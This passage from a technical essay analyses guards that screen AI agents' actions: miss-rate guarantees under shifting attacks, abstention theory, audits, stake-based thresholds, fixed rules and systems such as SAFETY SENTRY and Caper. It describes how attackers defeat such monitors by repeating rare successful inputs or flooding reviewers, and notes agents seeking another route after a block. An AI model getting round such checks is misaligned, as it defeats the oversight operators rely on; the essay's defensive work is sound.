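If the mix of attacks changes, the expected miss rate can rise by as much as the total variation distance between the old and new mixes. That distance is the largest difference between the probabilities that the two mixes give to any set of inputs. If a tenth of attacks are now of a kind missing from the calibration set, the distance is 0.1, and a guard calibrated to miss 1% could miss about 11%. Angelopoulos and colleagues prove a looser bound that also covers calibration examples from many different sources.

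They also give a correction for a known change. Each calibration attack gets a weight, which is how common inputs like it are now divided by how common they were before. The rule for an input x becomes

(Σ wᵢ · Lᵢ + w(x)) / (Σ wᵢ + w(x)) ≤ α,

where Lᵢ is 1 if the limit misses calibration attack i and 0 otherwise. Suppose x is of a kind that has become ten times as common, while the calibration attacks have an average weight of 1. With no misses, the rule requires 10/(n + 10) ≤ 0.01, or 990 attacks instead of 99. For a kind of attack that never occurred before, the weight is infinite and no amount of old data is enough.

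The guard itself can cause the change, because blocking an agent's action changes what the agent proposes next, as Ray (2026) points out in *What Can Be Enforced?*. Error rates measured on an agent running without a guard may therefore be wrong once the guard is in place. In Claude Code, for instance, an agent looks for another route after a block, so workarounds may be more common than in earlier logs. Ray also notes that a guard can satisfy a limit on misses by blocking everything, so the limit means little without the wrong-block rate.

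### When an attacker chooses the inputs

Attackers have a reason to find the guard's rare errors and repeat them. If a guard misses 1% of attacks, an attacker who makes 300 independent attempts has a 95% chance that at least one succeeds. The attacker can then send the successful text to every target. The guard then misses nearly all the attacks that arrive, even though it still misses only 1% of the calibration attacks. An attacker can also flood the reviewer with inputs that fall inside the deferral band.

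The certificate doesn't cover repeated attempts, but Jawad and colleagues tested them on 30 hidden attacks, with up to 100 altered versions of each. Two prompts that other methods optimised for average accuracy let through at least one version of 80% of the attacks. The CRISP prompt certified at 10% let through at least one version of at most 7%. That prompt missed 2% of ordinary test attacks, so if attempts were independent, at least one in 100 would have succeeded 87% of the time. Versions of the same attack therefore seem to succeed or fail together. But 7% of 30 is only two attacks, and the test used the same versions for every guard, whereas a real attacker could adapt to each refusal.

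Goldwasser, Kalai and colleagues (2020), in *Beyond Perturbations*, prove that abstention can preserve a guarantee even if an attacker knows the classifier and chooses every input. Their algorithm works as follows:

1. Train a classifier h on labelled examples.
2. Collect a batch of new inputs without labels.
3. Among classifiers of the same type, look for one that agrees with h on the training examples but disagrees with it on many of the new inputs.
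4. Abstain wherever the two disagree, then repeat the search until no such classifier remains.

This works because the true rule is one of the classifiers in the search, and it agrees with h on the training examples. If h were wrong on many of the inputs it still accepted, the true rule would disagree with h on those inputs, so the search couldn't have ended. A thousand copies of one successful attack are therefore suspicious as a group, even if each copy looks normal.

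For n labelled examples and n new inputs from any distribution, they define

ε* = √(8d · ln(2n)/n) + 8 · ln(16/δ)/n,

where d is the VC dimension, a measure of how flexible the type of classifier is. With a probability of at least 1 − δ, the system accepts and misclassifies at most 2ε* of future inputs like the new ones. It also abstains on at most ε* of inputs like the training examples. A similar bound holds for a batch that an attacker has chosen input by input.

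The conditions are hard for a guard to meet because the algorithm needs a batch of new inputs before it decides on any of them, and a guard usually has to decide at once. Goldwasser and colleagues suggest that operators could run such a check daily and flag suspicious inputs for inspection, which would catch some attacks after the fact.

The guarantee also requires that the true rule belong to the chosen type of classifier and stay the same. This condition can fail if the input doesn't include what each user authorised, because the same command may be allowed for one user and forbidden for another. Contested labels are also a problem. If even the best classifier of the chosen type errs on a share η of inputs, no method can guarantee that errors and abstentions together stay below roughly √η, up to a constant factor, or about 10% when η is 1%.

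The bound also requires a great deal of data. For d = 10 (a linear classifier with nine numbers per input), an ε* of 1% requires about 14 million labelled examples and as many new inputs. This is a worst-case figure, and the algorithm did well in small experiments on handwritten letters. But modern guards are far more flexible than a linear classifier, so the bound would be useless for them at any realistic sample size.

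The theorem limits deferral only for inputs like those in training. On new inputs, the share that the system defers can be as high as ε* plus the total variation distance between the distributions of training and new inputs. If the two distributions don't overlap, the system may defer every new input. The system would still decide most ordinary users' inputs automatically, but an attacker could send the reviewer any number of strange inputs.

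*Theoretical Foundations of Adversarially Robust Learning* (2023) concludes that abstention and unlabelled examples may be necessary against attackers who are not limited to small changes to familiar inputs. It also describes a follow-up algorithm by Kalai and Kanade that needs a less powerful search.

### Audits and recalibration

Operators can look for new kinds of missed attack by auditing a random sample of the inputs that software allowed. Suppose one input in 1,000 is an attack and the guard misses 20% of attacks. About one allowed input in 5,000 is then harmful, so an operator needs to audit about 15,000 inputs for a 95% chance of finding at least one miss. If auditors caught only 13.6% of attacks, as Anthropic's testers did, the operator would need to audit about 110,000.

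A clean audit can be misleading when attacks are rare. If an audit of 300 allowed inputs finds no harmful ones, the operator can be 95% confident that less than 1% of allowed inputs are harmful. But if only one input in 1,000 is an attack, a guard that misses every attack also keeps the harmful share below 1%, and it has a 74% chance of passing the audit. Small audits are better at detecting a sudden wave of attacks. If the guard misses a new kind of attack that makes up 1% of allowed inputs, an audit of 299 allowed inputs has a 95% chance of finding an example.

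Auditing more of the inputs that score just below the limit may find misses faster, but the operator also has to sample the lowest scores, where the confident misses are. To estimate the total, the operator then weights each miss found by one divided by its chance of being audited. Suppose an operator audits 10% of the allowed inputs with higher scores and finds three misses, and audits 0.1% of those with the lowest scores and finds one. The estimated total is 30 + 1,000 = 1,030 misses. This estimate is very uncertain because almost all of it depends on one miss, but auditing only the higher scores would have produced an estimate of 30.

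Audits also provide recent attacks for recalibration, which means choosing the limit again with new data. Salem and colleagues report that recalibration restored their guarantees after the form of the prompts changed. But if one input in 1,000 is an attack, finding 299 attacks through random audits takes about 299,000 reviews. Most operators will therefore need attacks from past incidents or from people hired to break the system, and these may not resemble the next real attacks.

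Wrong labels can distort the new limit. If 2% of the supposed attacks are harmless inputs that the guard rightly scores near zero, a 1% target forces the limit down until software defers about half of those harmless inputs. It also defers every ordinary input with a similar score.

Repeated recalibration gives the guarantee more chances to fail. If an operator recalibrates every month with 95% confidence and the results are independent, the chance that all 12 limits hold is 54%. To be 95% confident in the whole year, the operator needs 546 attacks without a miss each month instead of 299. For continuous checks, Schirmer and colleagues point to methods based on confidence sequences, whose bounds hold however often the operator checks.

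## Drawing the boundary by what is at stake

A miss rate counts every missed attack equally, so a guard that misses 1% of attacks could be missing trivial ones or disastrous ones. The running example also treats all misses alike, by setting C_M, the cost of a miss, at 100 for every input. But an agent does much more harm by mistakenly deleting a company's customer database than by mistakenly deleting a scratch file.

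If C_M depends on the input x, the lower limit with a perfect reviewer becomes C_R / C_M(x). The table keeps C_R at 0.5 and C_B at 1. Its last column shows how many allowed cases of that kind someone would have to label, finding none harmful, to be 95% confident that the harmful share is below the limit.

| Action | C_M | Allow below | Labelled cases needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deleting a scratch file | 2 | 0.25 | 11 |
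| Running example | 100 | 0.005 | 598 |
| Deleting a production database | 10,000 | 0.00005 | about 60,000 |

The upper limit is 0.5 in every row, but wrong blocks can also differ in how bad they are. If stopping an urgent security update is 20 times as bad as an ordinary wrong block, the upper limit for that update rises to 0.975.

Separate limits can save many reviews. Suppose an agent requests 1,000 deletions, 990 of scratch files and 10 of production databases, and each deletion has a 1% chance of being unwanted. The average C_M is about 102. A single limit based on that average would be 0.0049, so the software would send all 1,000 requests to review, at a cost of 500. With separate limits, it would allow the scratch file deletions at an expected cost of 20 and send the database deletions to review at a cost of 5.

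### Estimating the stakes

Software doesn't always have an estimate of how much harm a miss would do. McKenzie and colleagues trained probes to estimate this rather than whether a request is malicious, so an honest request for medical advice can count as high-stakes. When the best probe wrongly flagged 1% of low-stakes conversations, it detected only 43% of the high-stakes ones, compared with 55% for the best language model.

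Real conversations are probably harder to sort, because the researchers removed examples with ambiguous stakes from their data. But a false alarm about stakes only makes the software apply a stricter limit, so the worst result is an unnecessary review or block. An operator can therefore accept a false alarm rate far above 1% to find more high-stakes cases.

A small doubt about the stakes can change the lower limit a lot. Suppose an apparent scratch file has a 1% chance of being a production database, and the deletion is equally likely to be unwanted in either case. The expected C_M is then about 102 instead of 2, and the lower limit falls from 0.25 to about 0.005.

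### Fixed rules for the gravest acts

Few operators will ever see 60,000 deletions of production databases, let alone label them. Even a guard twice as good as it needs to be, with one unwanted deletion in every 40,000 it allows, would have only a 22% chance of passing the test by having none in 60,000.

A fixed rule such as "always ask before deleting a production database" might be worse than a perfectly calibrated threshold. The main argument for it is that nobody has to verify a probability of 1 in 20,000 to use it. The extra work it creates is also easy to predict, since it depends on how often such requests occur.

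*Autonomous Action Runtime Management (AARM)* (Errico, 2026) proposes a specification for software that checks agents' actions. The software blocks forbidden actions, such as dropping a production database or sending data to a domain known to be malicious, whatever the context. Whether other actions are allowed depends on context. For example, deleting database records may be fine if the user asked the agent to "clean up my test data".

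Whether to ask a reviewer or block outright depends on the reviewer's accuracy and the cost of a wrong block, C_B. Suppose 1% of requested database deletions are unwanted and the reviewer wrongly blocks 5% of the rest. If C_B is 1, asking is better than blocking only if the reviewer misses fewer than about 1 in 230 of the unwanted deletions. If C_B is 50, because the user urgently needs the deletion and has no other way to do it, the reviewer can miss up to 47%. Anthropic's testers missed 86%, so asking them would be worse than blocking even in that case.

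Users can often run the command themselves. If the agent is blocked, they then only have to do a little typing, and someone who has to type a command is less likely to approve it without thinking. This favours "always block" for rare, serious actions that a person can easily do by hand.

One objection to rules is that they stop a lot of harmless work while missing harms nobody thought to list. Chen and colleagues argue the first point, that rules for whole categories of action interrupt agents even when the particular action is harmless.

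Wu and colleagues provide evidence for both parts of this claim. They tested CARE, which checks shell commands against rules about syntax, file paths and origin, and passes unresolved cases to a language model. One of their benchmarks was SABER, a set of coding tasks in which the obvious way to fulfil a legitimate request does harm. CARE reduced the share of tasks that ended in harm from 19.7% to 15.0%, but it also reduced the share completed safely from 57.4% to 47.9%. On the 102 tasks with a concealed destructive tool, it blocked the harmful command only twice.

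These results are a good reason not to rely on rules alone, but they are weaker evidence against a short list of grave acts, because CARE's rules cover shell commands in general. In the example of 1,000 deletions, a rule about production databases affects 10 requests, while a rule about all deletions affects all 1,000. Adding the list doesn't make unlisted harms more likely to get through if the guard still scores everything that isn't on it. However, operators may trust the list and relax the guard. A rule that reads only the command can also miss a listed act, such as a database deletion inside a script.

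### A guard with a separate refusal

SAFETY SENTRY, the guard that Chen and colleagues built, learns some of these rules from its training labels. It reads the user's request, any stored preferences, the agent's earlier steps and the proposed action. It then chooses to execute the action, ask the user or refuse.

The labels follow a list of fourteen patterns. A large payment or a message to everyone gets the label "ask" even when the user appears to have authorised it, because it is consequential and hard to reverse. Leaking data or destroying audit records gets "refuse" whatever the user wants. "Ask" can therefore reflect high stakes as well as doubt about what the user intended.

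The model gives probabilities p_E, p_A and p_R to executing, asking and refusing. If p_R is the highest, the software refuses. Otherwise it calculates

q = p_E / (p_E + p_A)

and executes the action if q is at least τ, a threshold the operator chooses. For example, probabilities of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1 give a q of 0.67, so the software asks if τ is 0.68 and executes if τ is 0.5. Raising τ produces more questions but can't change a refusal.

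Chen and colleagues trained the 4-billion-parameter guard on 7,767 labelled steps. About half came from agents using real business software, including a password manager and a health-records system, and the rest came from public benchmarks. Two language models proposed the labels, and the researchers settled disagreements. They also tested the guard on an email service left out of training.

| Test and guard | Correct decisions | Asked when it should have executed | Executed when it should have asked |
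|---|---|---|---|
| Main test: SAFETY SENTRY | 91.0% | 5.1% | 5.0% |
| Main test: Claude Opus 4.7 | 72.7% | 13.5% | 14.8% |
| Main test: GPT-5.5 | 69.8% | 8.3% | 27.5% |
| Email service: SAFETY SENTRY | 85.4% | 16.5% | 7.7% |
| Email service: Claude Opus 4.7 | 80.8% | 11.5% | 20.5% |
| Email service: GPT-5.5 | 76.3% | 30.9% | 7.7% |

The large models had only a short prompt describing the criteria, while SAFETY SENTRY was trained on thousands of examples of how to apply them, which probably explains part of the gap in the main test. On the email service, SAFETY SENTRY got nine more of the 198 decisions right than Claude Opus 4.7. It made far fewer unauthorised executions there but asked more unnecessary questions.

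The operator can't weaken the separate refusal by changing τ, but the refusal is still a learned judgment that can be wrong. In the main test, SAFETY SENTRY failed to refuse 7.3% of the actions it should have refused.

Chen and colleagues also suggest setting τ separately for each service. The best-balanced value was 0.78 for the password manager, 0.50 for a database service and 0.38 for a ticketing service, which they interpret as stricter limits for riskier services. But they chose each value to minimise the sum of the two error rates in the table's last two columns, and that sum doesn't account for how much harm each error does. The order may only reflect how the guard's scores are distributed on the three services. An operator who cares more about unauthorised access to passwords would still have to set τ higher.

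One of the guard's mistakes shows why a fixed rule can be useful even with a stricter threshold. On the password manager, an agent proposed inviting someone to a legal department's account as an administrator, but the user had only heard second-hand that the data-protection officer approved. The guard should have asked. Instead it gave executing a probability of 0.892 and asking 0.073, so q was 0.92, and it would have executed the action even with a threshold of 0.78. A rule that always asks before granting administrator rights would have prevented the mistake. Little was at stake here, because the person was already an administrator.

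### Looking at the effects before deciding

Caper, the system from Wu and colleagues, runs a command in isolation and reports the effects to an approver, which can then see what the command does instead of estimating it. In one of their tasks, a user asks for a database migration, and the command "make migrate" also deletes three tables. The report shows the database shrinking from 32 to 20 kilobytes. The approver blocks the command and explains why. The agent then backs up the database and runs only the migration script.

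The report helps with both p and C_M, since the approver can see which files changed and judge whether the user asked for those changes. It also lists attempted network connections and text shown to the user. Applying a fixed rule to the same report would make it harder to hide a listed act inside a script.

In the tasks with concealed harm, the approver blocked the harmful command in 84.3% of the dangerous versions. Without the report, it blocked 61.8% of the harmless versions, compared with 1.0% when it had the report.

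More context didn't always help the approver: one of the 102 dangerous tasks ended in harm when it saw only the command and the report, compared with eight when it also saw the whole conversation. Users never wanted the concealed damage in these tasks, so the approver could recognise it without the conversation. It would need the conversation when deleting the same file could be either a mistake or what the user requested.

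SABER gives a better picture of the cost in blocked work.

| | Ended in harm | Completed safely | Declined or paused safely |
|---|---|---|---|
| No approval | 19.7% | 57.4% | 9.1% |
| Claude Code auto mode | 14.8% | 44.0% | 18.3% |
| Caper | 6.7% | 48.6% | 19.1% |

For every 100 tasks, Caper prevented 13 harmful outcomes and lost about 9 safe completions. This trade-off is worthwhile if a harmful outcome is at least 0.7 times as bad as an unfinished task. But SABER's tasks are dangerous by design, and ordinary work would have fewer harms to prevent. Wu and colleagues corrected errors in the benchmark's scoring, but Caper had the lowest rate of harm under the original scoring too.

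A review adds a modest amount of time and expense. The isolated run adds about half a second to an allowed command and 1.5 seconds to a blocked one, and the approver typically takes another 3.2 seconds. Model fees rise from $0.006 to $0.019 per task.

Caper observes only one run, so a malicious program could behave well until it detects that it has left isolation. Neither benchmark tests this. Caper also can't try a bank transfer and then undo it, so a fixed rule may still be the best safeguard for serious actions outside the computer.

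### When no reviewer answers

A deferred input still needs a decision if the reviewer is asleep or has too many other requests. The software can handle this in at least six ways.

| Default action | What it changes | When it fails |
|---|---|---|
| Block | Avoids C_M but risks C_B | The action was harmless and urgent |
| Allow | Avoids C_B but risks C_M | An attacker can keep the reviewer busy |
| Delay | Adds the cost of waiting to C_R | The action is urgent or the situation changes |
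| Request information | Changes p, for the price of getting an answer | The answer is unreliable or can't change the decision |
| Take a reversible step | Lowers C_M | Nobody undoes the step in time |
| Pass on with a warning | Lowers C_B compared with blocking | The model ignores the warning |

When no reviewer answers, whether to block or allow a request depends on p and on what is at stake. Blocking has the lower expected loss when p is above C_B / (C_M + C_B), which is 1 in 3 for the scratch file and about 1 in 10,000 for the production database. At p = 0.3, allowing the scratch file's deletion has an expected loss of 0.6, and blocking it has one of 0.7. At p = 0.01, allowing the database's deletion has an expected loss of 100, and blocking it has one of 0.99.

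#### Waiting or finding out more

Errico's specification includes a delay option called "defer", which suspends an action when the software lacks the information to allow or deny it safely. In the running example at p = 0.3, a perfect review results in a loss 0.2 lower than blocking does, so waiting for one is worthwhile only if the wait adds a loss of less than 0.2.

In one of Errico's examples, an agent tries to replace login credentials outside the usual maintenance hours. The request may be suspicious, but delaying it gives an attacker more time to use the old credentials if they have leaked. A delayed action also needs an expiry time and another default that applies once that time has passed. If a reviewer does answer, the software should check that the action would still have the same effect, because a branch that was safe to delete when the agent made the request may contain new work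 by the time it is approved.

The software may be able to get the missing fact without the reviewer, for example by looking up who owns a computing job. This helps only if the answer could change the decision and the source is trustworthy. If the answer lowers the chance that a database deletion is unwanted from 1% to 0.1%, blocking still has the lower expected loss. The agent's own explanation is a poor source, which is why auto mode withholds it from its classifier.

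#### Making the action reversible

Software can sometimes replace a permanent action with a reversible one, such as moving a file to a recycling folder or saving an email as a draft. If a backup reduces the cost of wrongly deleting a database from 10,000 to 5, the expected cost of allowing the deletion at p = 0.01 falls from 100 to 0.05, plus the cost of the backup.

That calculation assumes someone notices the mistake. YoloFS, a system from *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files*, holds an agent's file changes in a temporary area and shows the agent a summary after each command. A person is supposed to review the changes before they become permanent. Wu and colleagues tested what happened before that review, when only the agent could undo mistakes. In the 102 tasks with concealed harm, the agent reversed at least one change in 66 runs, and 3 of those ended in harm, compared with 33 of the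 36 runs in which it reversed nothing.

The overall rate of harm was 35.3%, compared with 71.6% without any approval, so reversibility helped considerably even with no reviewer. On SABER, however, the rate was slightly higher with YoloFS (21.2%) than without any approval (19.7%). That difference could be chance, but Wu and colleagues point out that undoing changes doesn't help once a password has left the computer.

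#### Passing the input on with a warning

In *Guardian-as-an-Advisor*, Huang, Zhuang and colleagues (2026) propose that a guard should advise a chatbot instead of blocking prompts. Their guard labels each prompt harmful or harmless and writes a short explanation. If it labels the prompt harmful, the software puts the explanation before the prompt, and the chatbot answers under its own rules. A request for an explicit story could then get a romantic but non-explicit one instead of a refusal.

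If the model is warned about flagged prompts instead of being made to refuse them, harmless prompts still get an answer, but some harmful ones may too. Huang and colleagues prove that a warning adds at most β to the expected harm, compared with refusing every flagged prompt. Here β is an upper bound on how often the model gives a forbidden answer despite the warning, and the worst possible harm counts as 1. They argue that clear explanations should make β very small.

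How small it needs to be depends on p. Suppose the model answers harmless prompts normally after a warning and ignores the warning on a share β of harmful ones. A warning then has a lower expected cost than blocking if

β < (1 − p) · C_B / (p · C_M).

With the running costs, the model can ignore up to 49% of warnings at p = 0.02, but only 2.3% at p = 0.3. Warnings are therefore most useful when an input is probably harmless, and are a poor substitute for blocking when it is probably harmful.

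The experiments don't settle whether warnings change how models answer harmful requests. Huang and colleagues compared GPT-4o-mini's answers with and without advice on prompts containing typing errors and other noise, and on prompts that tested its honesty about its limits. A language model judged the answers and chose those written with the guard's advice 63.1% of the time on noisy prompts and 68.8% on honesty prompts. When GPT-4o wrote the advice instead, the judge favored the answers written without advice on noisy prompts, by 59.1% to 39.5%, so a warning can also make a harmless answer worse.

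The guard correctly identified 86.0% of harmful prompts. When the guard misclassifies a harmful prompt as ordinary, the software passes it on unchanged, without a warning. In simulations where 0.1% to 10% of prompts were harmful, the system increased the average response time by 2% to 10%.
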